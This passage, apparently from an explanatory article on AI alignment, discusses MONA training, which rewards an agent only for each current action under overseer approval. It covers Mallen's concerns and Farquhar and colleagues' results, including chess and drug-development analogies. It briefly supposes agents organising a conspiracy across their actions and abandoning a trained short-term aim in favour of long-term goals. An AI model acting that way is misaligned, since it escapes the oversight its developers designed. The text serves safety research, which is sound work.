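An agent that seeks return only on its current action would find it even harder to organize a conspiracy, since one action can contain only a small part of a plan. Mallen is only somewhat reassured by this, because an agent that cared even slightly about return on its other actions could still cooperate across them.

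### Long projects without long-term aims

The remaining objection is that people want AI systems to do work that takes months, and an agent that cares only about the next hour might do it badly. But a long project can consist of steps that each look worthwhile to an overseer who does care about the final result. In drug development, for example, an agent can earn approval for choosing a sensible experiment today without caring whether the drug reaches patients in five years.

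Farquhar and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. If approval equals the true value of the next situation, assuming the best possible play from there, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from the next situation onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess player could always choose the move that would give a strong coach the best chance of winning if the coach then took over. That player would be at least as strong as the coach without ever planning a whole game.

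An overseer who underestimates an unfamiliar strategy will steer the agent away from it, so people would lose some discoveries that ordinary training might make. Nobody knows how much they would lose on real research projects, because the published experiments with language models have only two steps.

Mallen suggests a way to recover some of that performance. Developers could use MONA to train an agent that seeks return on each action, then tell it that a particular task has no separate approval and that every action will receive the final score. The agent would then maximise the return on each action by working towards a high final score, but it would still care only about the return on its current action. Training with MONA favours such an agent but does not guarantee one.

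Even if developers succeed in giving an agent a short-term aim, the agent may abandon it on reflection. Mallen argues that an agent with an aim such as maximizing current reward has little reason to preserve that aim for the future, so any small long-term aim has an advantage.
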